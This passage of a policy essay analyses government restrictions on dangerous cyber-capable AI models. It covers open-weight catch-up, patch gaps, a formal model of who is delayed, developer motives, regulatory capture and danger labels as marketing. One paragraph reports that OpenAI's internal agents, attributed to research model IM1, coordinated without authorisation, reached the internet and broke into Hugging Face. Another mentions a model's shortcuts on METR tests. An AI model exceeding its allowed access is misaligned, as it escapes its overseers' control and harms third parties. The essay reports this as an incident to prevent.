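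The gap seems smaller for AI in general. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. The cyber estimates are the right ones for a designation based on hacking skill.

By Epoch AI's estimate, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between early October and early November. That forecast looks about right. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model could complete the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the gap in this case was about five months.

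The 13-day restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Argon covered only about 9% of a lead that long. When they ended, the public got hosted models with safeguards, but attackers who wanted a comparable model without safeguards still had to wait for an open-weight one. Most of the protection after day 13 came from the safeguards and the time rivals needed to catch up.

The lag is only a rough guide to when attackers become dangerous. State hackers might become dangerous sooner, by stealing a model's weights or using a good model of their own. Other attackers may struggle to run the models they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, an earlier model, though criminals could rent them. Computing costs are unlikely to stop many people. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network would cost about $85 at Anthropic's advertised prices and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek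 V4-Pro.

### What defenders have to do in that time

Once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write and test a repair, and get users to install it. By late May, Anthropic thought these later steps had replaced finding flaws as the main limit on progress. Repairing the first 10,000 serious flaws the programme found would take 200 days at a rate of 50 a day, even if nobody found any more.

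Publishing a repair also creates a danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish repairs in the browser's open code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The victim had to click only once. Defenders therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a repair and installing it, which early access to a better model won't do by itself.

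The repair work was under strain by the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October", about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert sees the pressure on responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. That may be true, but the pressure also suggests that the first six months were not enough time for the repairs.

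In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found using AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to defenders. This could speed up the slow steps. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

### A formal model of who is delayed

A restriction could slow defenders more than attackers. Commey examines this with a mathematical model in which a laboratory already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep access under its control, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with default safeguards, or publish them with almost none. The best policy has the highest total benefit minus harm over time. Later years count for less, and publishing the weights incurs an extra penalty because nobody can recall them.

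Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can try to find a substitute for a restricted model by stealing weights, copying a hosted model or using a foreign one. Ordinary defenders can try too, but they often have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easily available.

Under a restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a random time, and each group's chance of finding one in the next month stays constant until it succeeds. Write λ for a group's yearly rate of success and ρ for the discount rate, which measures how much less later years count. The group's expected time with the capability, after discounting, is then:

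λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

During a restriction, a group's use of the capability rises with λ, the yearly rate at which it finds substitutes. Sophisticated attackers therefore get more use of the capability than defenders if, and only if, the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

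Commey also works out how much immediate publication would add to each group's expected capability at a later date. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, the gain after t years is:

q × e^(−λt)

Suppose the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1). After one year, publication adds 0.50 for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated attackers, because most of those attackers would have had a substitute by then. But an opportunistic attacker with no other source gains the full 1. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even when it hardly slows down foreign spies.

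For a head start to work, the selected defenders must turn their access into protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders do this at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. With these values, the chance of success is 8% with a 13-day head start, 33% with 63 days, and 61% with six and a half months. An unlimited head start would raise it to only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

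The 8% figure is too pessimistic for GPT-5.6 and Argon, because both were released to the public as hosted models with safeguards and without published weights. But 13 days is very little time to repair software, so those two restrictions make more sense as a final test of the safeguards than as a head start for defenders.

Commey then compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Controlled access did best where opportunistic misuse was severe.

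Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, a serious weakness that Commey partly acknowledges. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, everyone could download it on the same day. If most substitutes become available this way, a restriction gives sophisticated attackers less of an advantage than Commey's model implies. The model also has no separate policy for a hosted service that anyone can use, which is how most frontier models reach the public. It is more useful as a list of what officials should measure than as a guide to whether they should withhold a particular AI model.

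### Uses that a restriction does not reach

A ban on general release doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was running internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards. The company's investigation in August attributed the break-in mainly to IM1, a research model that had never been released outside the company. The agents had worked together without authorisation and got access to the internet. To prevent a repeat, a designation would have to cover testing and internal use, with limits on a model's internet access and on who may reduce its safeguards.

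Federal agencies, which were among the first to get Mythos 5 in June, also continue to use it. According to Commey, a national security memorandum from the same month directs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing systems used for their missions. This is reasonable for a military, which can't lose its software during an operation. But it removes the developer's power to cut off access, which is the main control on every other approved user.

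An American designation doesn't bind foreign developers. US controls on chips may slow the training of Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. Open-weight models may also have very weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks it received in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

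### The cost to those left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. By June, about 200 organisations had been admitted to Glasswing or invited to join, at most 0.2% of that number. The others benefited when a partner repaired software they used, but they got no help with programs they had written themselves, badly configured networks or attacks already under way.

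Smaller security companies also complain that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while most of their smaller competitors did not. Restricted access also makes it harder for outside researchers to check a developer's claims. Few independent results on GPT-5.6 were available during the preview. SecureBio, a nonprofit, recorded its highest scores yet on several expert-level biology tests, but METR could not clearly measure how long the model could work alone. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if the model's shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Giving more teams access might have narrowed that range.

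Favouritism is hard to rule out when nobody publishes the criteria for access. OpenAI didn't name its partners or say what kinds of organisations they were, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had favoured political allies. Companies can also show favouritism, and Google published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Some partners have good reason to keep their names from attackers, but a developer could still publish its criteria, the number of partners in each industry, and how many applicants it turned down.

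OpenAI objected to its own preview on similar grounds, saying that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. The point is fair, though the company obviously wanted to sell its model. Exclusion probably did little harm over 13 days, but over six months it could do a lot, especially to defenders who are already under attack.

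The case for a restriction is strongest just after a big jump in ability, when no comparable model is available and a few well-placed partners can repair software for everyone else. It weakens as rivals catch up, so the list of approved users should grow over time. Commey recommends that officials review a restriction whenever a comparable foreign model appears or the cost of running one falls sharply. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November was a good occasion for such a review. Keeping filters on for anonymous customers still makes sense because filters deter casual attackers. But there seems to be little reason to give a small hospital's security team less access to Mythos 5 than a criminal has to its Chinese equivalent.

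## Why a developer might ask for the designation

A developer that thinks its model is too dangerous can keep it off the market, so it needs another reason to involve the government. Plausible reasons include fear of lawsuits and fear that a less careful rival will release first. However, no developer appears to have publicly asked officials to declare one of its own models too dangerous for general release. The leading laboratories have instead asked for general rules, which would also apply to their rivals.

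### What developers have asked for

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June 2026, the day after it launched Fable 5 and two days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed high safety standards.

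The framework is more tentative than the essay and lists options for governments. Under the main option, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also listed possible checks on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for any remedy and to hold equally capable models to the same standards. The equal-treatment rule would have mattered most in June, when GPT-5.5 stayed online.

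The framework has no procedure for a developer that wants a restriction on its own model. The developer's own risk assessment could give the agency grounds to act, but the framework treats deploying such a model as a violation, so the developer would be reporting itself for a fine. Amodei's comparison with aircraft offers no precedent for such a request either, since manufacturers apply to have aircraft certified as safe, not as dangerous.

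OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, and said at the time that government control of access should not become the long-term default. It called the limit a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", as Roytburg and Nolan reported. OpenAI also said the model had not reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, the most serious in its own policy. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one.

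On 30 November 2026, the leaders of three laboratories called for limits within hours of each other (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside each company. Amodei also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to be able to block training or release. He suggested that CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could decide when a pause was necessary (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

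In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In an interview that week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

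Amodei wants a statute, Altman and Brockman emphasise shared standards, and Hassabis supported a principle without detailed rules. None of them offered his own company's model for an official finding of danger. Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but a developer may ask hoping the answer is no. The government doesn't have to publish its answers, so a developer could have privately requested the label without outsiders knowing.

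### Fear of causing harm

The simplest motive is that a company's leaders believe a release would hurt people. There is fairly good evidence of such fears. VandeHei and Allen cite an Axios report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said it did so because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

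A binding designation would hold a company to its own decision not to release a model, even if money ran short or the leadership changed. Any designation would also let other developers whose models were about to reach the same ability know of the danger, which they would not learn if the company shelved its model quietly.

A developer can withhold a model without a designation, as Anthropic and Google both did in 2026. Under the present American scheme, designating a model as a covered frontier model doesn't oblige anyone to withhold it, so the scheme does little for a worried developer that the developer couldn't do itself.

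### Legal cover

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, limits its model to trusted partners, and a thief steals one partner's account and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital sues Larch for negligence. Larch could reply that it had told the government about the danger, accepted a restriction and given access only to organisations on a list that officials had seen. American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

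The designation would also help the hospital, because it would show that Larch knew how dangerous the model was. Larch would be in even more trouble if it later put the model on general release while the designation was still in force. Larch's lawyer might therefore value the official removal of a designation more than the designation itself, since removal looks like government approval.

Anthropic's public position is some evidence that it does not want the designation for legal cover. Its June framework says that compliance with federal rules should not bring immunity or even a presumption against liability. Amodei repeated the point in November: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage with approval. A company that mainly wanted legal cover would be unlikely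 to volunteer to give it up. Other developers may want legal cover more, but none has publicly asked for a designation on these grounds.

### Protection from a harsher order

A developer might accept a mild restriction early to avoid a severe one later. In June, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 and then had to switch it off for everyone, while OpenAI accepted a limit on GPT-5.6 and could keep serving some partners until the general release. The two companies' relations with the White House may explain some of the difference in outcomes, but any developer comparing the two cases would see an advantage in cooperating.

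The leaked draft bill suggests that Anthropic worries about arbitrary orders. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after an unpredictable administration singled it out. The bill's requirement that Commerce go to court first fits that reading.

A designation offers much weaker protection than a court hearing. Executive Order 14409 leaves all the government's other powers in place, so officials could designate Larch's model one day and require an export licence the next. They might even cite the designation as evidence for the licence. Anthropic's draft had the same gap. Mowshowitz records Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, saying that the court procedure would not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls". In practice, a developer's protection seems to come from the goodwill of officials, which it can earn by sharing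 its model early without asking for a designation.

### Help with security

A model that is too dangerous to release is also worth stealing, and few companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service alone. In its framework, Anthropic proposes channels for developers to tell the government and each other about attempts to copy their models. It also suggests trials in which agencies run or help to run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses in a company's defences. Amodei wants developers to work with the government against "major threat actors".

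A designation could help officials decide which companies need this help first. But the framework would offer it to every large developer, without requiring a finding of danger. Thieves could also use a public label to identify which weights were worth stealing, so a developer that wanted protection would probably prefer to ask for it in private.

### Access to government customers

A designation could keep some customers away from Larch but bring in public bodies, because the executive order tells officials to help them obtain covered models where appropriate. Federal agencies were also among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June.

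There is little evidence that developers want the designation to improve their reputation or sales. Federal agencies bought Claude before the category existed, and they can buy a model on general release just as easily. Proven ability also doesn't guarantee federal sales. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in a dispute over contract terms, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The designation would help reputation and sales more widely only if customers took it as proof of quality.

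### Pressure to release first

A developer may want to wait but fear that a rival won't. Suppose that Larch and a competitor, Alder, finish equally dangerous models in the same week. The numbers below stand for everything each company cares about, including revenue, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

| | Alder releases | Alder withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Larch releases | Larch 4, Alder 4 | Larch 10, Alder 1 |
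| Larch withholds | Larch 1, Alder 10 | Larch 6, Alder 6 |

If Alder withholds, Larch gets 10 by releasing and 6 by withholding. If Alder releases, Larch gets 4 by releasing and 1 by withholding. Larch does better by releasing in both cases, and so does Alder. Both therefore release and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had withheld, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two developers, Larch and Alder, each get a payoff of 4 if both release their models and 6 if neither does. If only one releases, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. If a designation binds only the applicant, Larch won't apply, because Alder would still release and Larch would get 1 instead of 4. If the designation binds every model above a capability threshold, it stops both companies and each gets 6. Larch could therefore sincerely support the general rule while refusing to volunteer for a restriction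 of its own and releasing models until the rule took effect. The laboratories have done something close to this, though a company that only pretended to worry about the risks would behave in much the same way.

The rule needs a penalty large enough to change a company's choice. Releasing alone gains a company 4 points over joint restraint (10 − 6), so a fine worth more than 4 points makes withholding the better choice whatever the rival does. An equally large reward for withholding would also work. Amodei thinks such rewards exist. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. He admits that commercial competition also discourages such practices, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

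Larch and Alder might also cooperate without a law if they expect to face the same choice with every new model. Suppose that each withholds as long as the other does, and that both release every time after the first breach. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the current one. Withholding is then at least as good as breaking the agreement if:

6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 4δ / (1 − δ)

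This holds when δ, the weight a company gives to the next round, is at least two-thirds. A company may give the next round much less weight if it is short of cash or expects one model to decide the whole contest.

Such an agreement also requires each company to know what the other is doing. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called giving evaluators employee-like access the key step for verifying promises to slow down. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given this access to METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Amodei also warned that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

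Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Reuters drew attention to the difference, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). A company that waits falls less far behind when its competitors have to wait too, so it would be unreasonable to call the difference hypocrisy.

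Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview doesn't fit this example. It withheld the model in April, when no law bound its rivals, and kept it restricted after reports in May that GPT-5.5 had caught up. Withholding alone must sometimes cost less than the table shows, perhaps because a restricted model still earns money from partners. The example also leaves out developers beyond the reach of American law. If a Chinese company publishes a comparable open-weight model five months later, a rule that binds Larch and Alder delays general access to that capability by at most five months.

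The same table could describe two companies that want to limit competition. Both might prefer to withhold their new models because the world would be safer, or because they could keep charging high prices for their older ones. The table doesn't include customers, so a rule that raises both companies' scores could make the public worse off.

### Rules that weigh more heavily on rivals

Compliance costs can give a large developer an advantage because many of them don't grow with the size of the business. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, they take 4% of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million and 0.2% at one that brings in $10 billion. The larger company might welcome the rule even if it thought the audits were useless.

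David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made this argument about Amodei's November plan, which he called "regulatory capture." He wrote that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models. In his view, the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

The charge would be weak against Anthropic's June framework, whose size thresholds exempt most start-ups. A mid-sized laboratory just above the thresholds would have a stronger complaint, since it would face the same duties as a company twenty times its size. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that people can download and customise. Congress can't fully satisfy both groups, because exempting small developers also exempts any dangerous models they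 build.

Open-weight developers have more to fear from a general power to restrict models than closed developers do, because they could not comply with an order to withdraw one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their commercial advantage. This competition gives the laboratories a motive, but the same models are making it easier for attackers to get dangerous tools, so an honest developer might also become more worried now.

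The White House's framework exempts open-weight models from the covered frontier model designation, so the designation burdens closed developers but not their open-weight rivals. The supposed wish to hurt those rivals therefore doesn't explain why anyone would ask for the designation in its current form. A developer with that aim would lobby for a new law.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

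Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said on the day of the June framework that critics were sure to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published in September, reported that both companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set their own safety terms before they sold shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential threats distracted from present harms such as the military use of AI. Sacks blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

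The companies replied that their record showed they were serious. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman has also warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands and supported independent auditors. Auditors would restrain the large laboratories but do little to spread power.

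Amodei gave the most detailed defence on 21 October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The company first had Mythos-class models in February but did not release one to the public until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He added that Anthropic's biology safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors sometimes cite them to promote their own products.

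These costs are probably real but smaller than four months of lost sales. Any developer needs time to test a new model, so part of the delay would have happened anyway, and partners were using Mythos Preview from April. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules than Anthropic does, thinks the company sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

The cost of the November delays is harder to estimate. Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was unhappy with its progress by January. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month, and Parekh cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or they may have liked something else in the announcement,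 but one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence either way.

The leaked bill weakens both sides' arguments. It let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for what counts as a safe model, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would have drafted strict rules. According to Hashim, it did include good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. However, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That looks like a different kind of self-interest from what Sacks alleges, since it would have protected Anthropic from being shut down without burdening others much. Gold (2026) describes Anthropic in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* as a company long known for promoting safety that suddenly found itself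 on the defensive.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That position was much closer to the June framework than to the draft. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company changed its mind or merely yielded to criticism.

Critics can draw a better argument from Amodei's September essay, which says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserves every company's position benefits the leaders most. It may also be the only kind they would accept, because a company that expected to lose its lead would have good reason to oppose the law. Congress could reduce this advantage by letting smaller developers catch up to the threshold without a wait. The leading laboratories' response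 to such a clause would be better evidence of their motives than their essays are.

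## How the label can become a marketing signal

An official who finds a model too dangerous for the public also confirms that it is unusually powerful. The official has no model to sell, so customers have more reason to believe the finding than an advertisement. Some critics therefore regard the label as free publicity. Their theory is plausible and has a good precedent in computer advertising, but nobody appears to have measured this effect for an AI model.

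### The charge of "doom marketing"

During the June shutdown, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, posted that the "too dangerous" label was good marketing. He defended the idea on television on 29 June, in Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026). He said the big laboratories had been doing "doom marketing" for years and gave GPT-2 as an early example. He thought it fair for the government to look more closely at models whose makers had promoted them this way.

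Delangue isn't neutral, because his company depends on open models and he wanted governments to treat them differently from closed ones. He also argued that companies as large as Anthropic can afford to deal with regulators, while start-ups and universities can't. If that is true, it supports his theory, because a label that costs a company little is easier to exploit.

Nathan Lambert, who also writes about open models, replied by blaming vague regulation. The June events fit his complaint. Evans (2026) described officials "banning and unbanning products with no process or transparency". When officials don't explain what is wrong with a model, customers can imagine almost any danger, and the developer has little reason to correct them.

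Most of the criticism, however, is about developers' own statements. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called Anthropic's Mythos announcement "a marketing post" in The Guardian. She told The Observer that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or reported how often it raised false alarms. She also complained that the limited release kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. This last objection applies to any restricted model, because the restriction makes the model sound impressive and also prevents outside experts from testing it.

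Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about system cards. The cards resemble the side-effect warnings that drug companies must include in commercials, but AI companies publish them voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour and left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. Writers such as Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story, which the essay calls "the best advertising money can't buy". An official designation would be even more useful as advertising, because a regulator would issue it.

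Warnings about Mythos Preview helped get the White House involved in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's argument that executives call AI dangerous partly because doing so helps keep regulators away.

Epoch AI's review found a real jump in Claude Mythos's ability to write exploits. This undercuts Newport's earlier suggestion, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, that the model might be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. Newport's broader advice was to discount AI companies' claims until outsiders had tested them, which was reasonable in April because few outsiders had.

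Amodei has answered the charge mainly by pointing to a different criticism. In August he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that people should raise this "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He may be right about which criticism matters more, but that doesn't settle whether warnings help to sell models.

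### When a costly label is informative

Every developer would like customers to think its model is the best, so customers discount a developer's claim that it is. In *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2001), the economist Michael Spence considers markets where sellers know more about quality than buyers do and have reason to exaggerate it. A seller can still convince buyers by doing something that a seller of worse goods would find too expensive to copy.

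Spence's main example was education. Employers often can't tell in advance who will be productive, but productive workers can show it by getting a formal education, according to Econlib's *Michael Spence*. This works if studying is harder for less productive workers, and it could work even if the education taught nothing useful. The Nobel Prize's page on him, *A. Michael Spence*, says other economists have applied the idea to companies that pay dividends to show that they are profitable.

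A danger designation could work in the same way. Suppose the label is worth 100 to any developer in extra prestige and later sales. Delayed sales cost a strong developer 60 and a weak one 120, perhaps because few partners want a weak developer's model while it is restricted. If the government then starts to steer hospitals and local authorities towards labelled models, the weak developer has buyers during the restriction, and its cost falls to 70.

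| | Strong developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the label | 100 | 100 |
| Cost without the new partner sales | 60 | 120 |
| Gain from applying | 40 | −20 |
| Cost with the new partner sales | 60 | 70 |
| Gain from applying | 40 | 30 |

Without the new sales, only the strong developer applies, so a customer can infer from the label that the model is strong. If those sales are available, both developers apply and the customer can't tell which model is strong. A policy that makes a restriction less painful for everyone can therefore make the label uninformative. Executive Order 14409 has some of this problem because it directs officials to help public bodies obtain covered models.

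CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of cost that can make a company's commitment credible. The company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can pay a sunk cost at the start, such as building a testing laboratory, or accept instalment costs that it will have to pay later. It can also pay a reducible cost, which it may recover over time. A restriction with no partner sales is mostly an instalment cost, because the developer loses more each week. Partner sales make the cost reducible, which makes the restriction less convincing.

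Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and so permanently lost the chance to launch first. It is less clear what Anthropic sacrificed by holding back Mythos Preview, because it could sell access to partners while the public waited.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how AI companies show good intentions, and how hard it is to send such a signal without doing what it is supposed to prove. This might be quite easy with a danger designation. A developer could submit a research model that it never planned to sell, perhaps because the model was too expensive to run for millions of customers. It would then lose almost nothing from the restriction but get the same headlines as a developer that gave up a planned product.

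Officials would presumably test a model before labelling it, so a weak developer couldn't get the label just by asking. But if the test takes safeguards into account, a model can be labelled dangerous either because it is very capable or because its safeguards are very bad. A mediocre model with hardly any filters might reach the same threshold as an excellent one with decent filters. Customers who took the label as proof of quality would then be rewarding carelessness. A label based only on the underlying model's ability would avoid this, but it would also be more useful to developers as advertising because it would be better evidence of quality.

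### How much a buyer learns from the label

How much a customer should infer depends on how often officials label models that are not especially good. Suppose that 30 of 100 models are truly top-tier and that officials label 80% of them. Under a strict test they also label 10% of the rest, and under a loose one 60%. The buyer's confidence that a labelled model is top-tier under the strict test is:

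(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 77%

The same calculation for the loose test gives 36%.

| | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier models with the label | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Other models with the label | 7 of 70 | 42 of 70 |
| Chance that a labelled model is top-tier | 77% | 36% |
| Chance that an unlabelled model is top-tier | 9% | 18% |

A buyer who knew nothing about a model would put the chance at 30%, so the loose label hardly helps. The absence of a label also becomes less informative. But an advertiser would still benefit from a loose label if buyers thought the test was strict, which is quite possible when the test is secret.

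If buyers learn how loose the test is, the label loses some of its value. Suppose every applicant gets the label, and it is worth 100 when all the labelled models are top-tier, 50 when half of them are, and so on. Weak developers whose cost is 70 will keep applying until the label is worth only 70. If there are 30 strong developers, this happens once about 13 weak ones have joined, because 30 is roughly 70% of 43. Each strong developer, whose cost is 60, then gains 10 instead of 40. So a strong developer that wanted the label for advertising would have good reason to support a strict test, and to complain if officials gave the label to weaker rivals.

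Buyers can also run their own tests. A bank that tries three models on its own code will learn much more than it could from a government label. The label matters more when only a small group can use the model, which is also when developers tend to make their most dramatic claims.

### The Power Mac G4

Apple used an export restriction as advertising in 1999. On 31 August, Apple (1999) launched the Power Mac G4 and called it the first personal computer with "supercomputer-level performance", meaning more than a billion calculations a second. At the time, the United States limited exports of high-performance computers to countries it considered security risks, and the G4 exceeded the limit. Apple's leader, Steve Jobs, announced that the company was barred from exporting the machine to more than 50 countries, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*.

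Apple's 30-second television advertisement surrounded the Power Mac G4 with tanks and played the theme from the war film The Great Escape. The narrator said that "a personal computer has been classified as a weapon by the US government", and that the Pentagon wanted to keep it out of the wrong hands. It ended with a joke about computers with Intel's Pentium chips: "As for Pentium PCs, well they're harmless." The dispute over Fable 5 prompted Tom's Hardware to retell the story in *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*.

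TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* explains why the central claim was misleading. The export law covered ordinary goods that could add significantly to a country's military potential, so it could cover a computer that was not a weapon. The limit for countries such as Russia and China was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, and the 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 million. President Clinton's administration had authorised a much higher limit in July, the month before the launch, but it did not take effect until January 2000, so the old limit applied to the machine for about four months.

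Apple advertised the restriction while its executives said they were trying to get it lifted. The company wanted both foreign sales and publicity, and since it couldn't change the rule quickly, it used the rule for publicity. Anthropic likewise had good reason to fight the June order even if the order also made Fable 5 sound impressive.

The restriction cost Apple few sales, because it could still sell the G4 at home, in Canada and Mexico, and in most allied countries. In Spence's terms, that made it a weak signal, since a slightly worse computer maker would gladly have given up the same sales for the same publicity. It also set Apple apart only briefly, because Intel and AMD soon passed the old limit too. The June order cost Anthropic much more, since the company lost every Fable 5 customer in the world.

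The G4 is good evidence that a company will advertise an official restriction when it can, but much weaker evidence that this works, since no one seems to have measured the advertisement's effect on sales.

### Whether warnings attract people

Psychologists have tested the idea more directly on films, games, food and cigarettes. One theory is that a warning makes a product less attractive because people don't want to be harmed. The rival "forbidden fruit" theory is that people resent being told what to do, so they want the product more.

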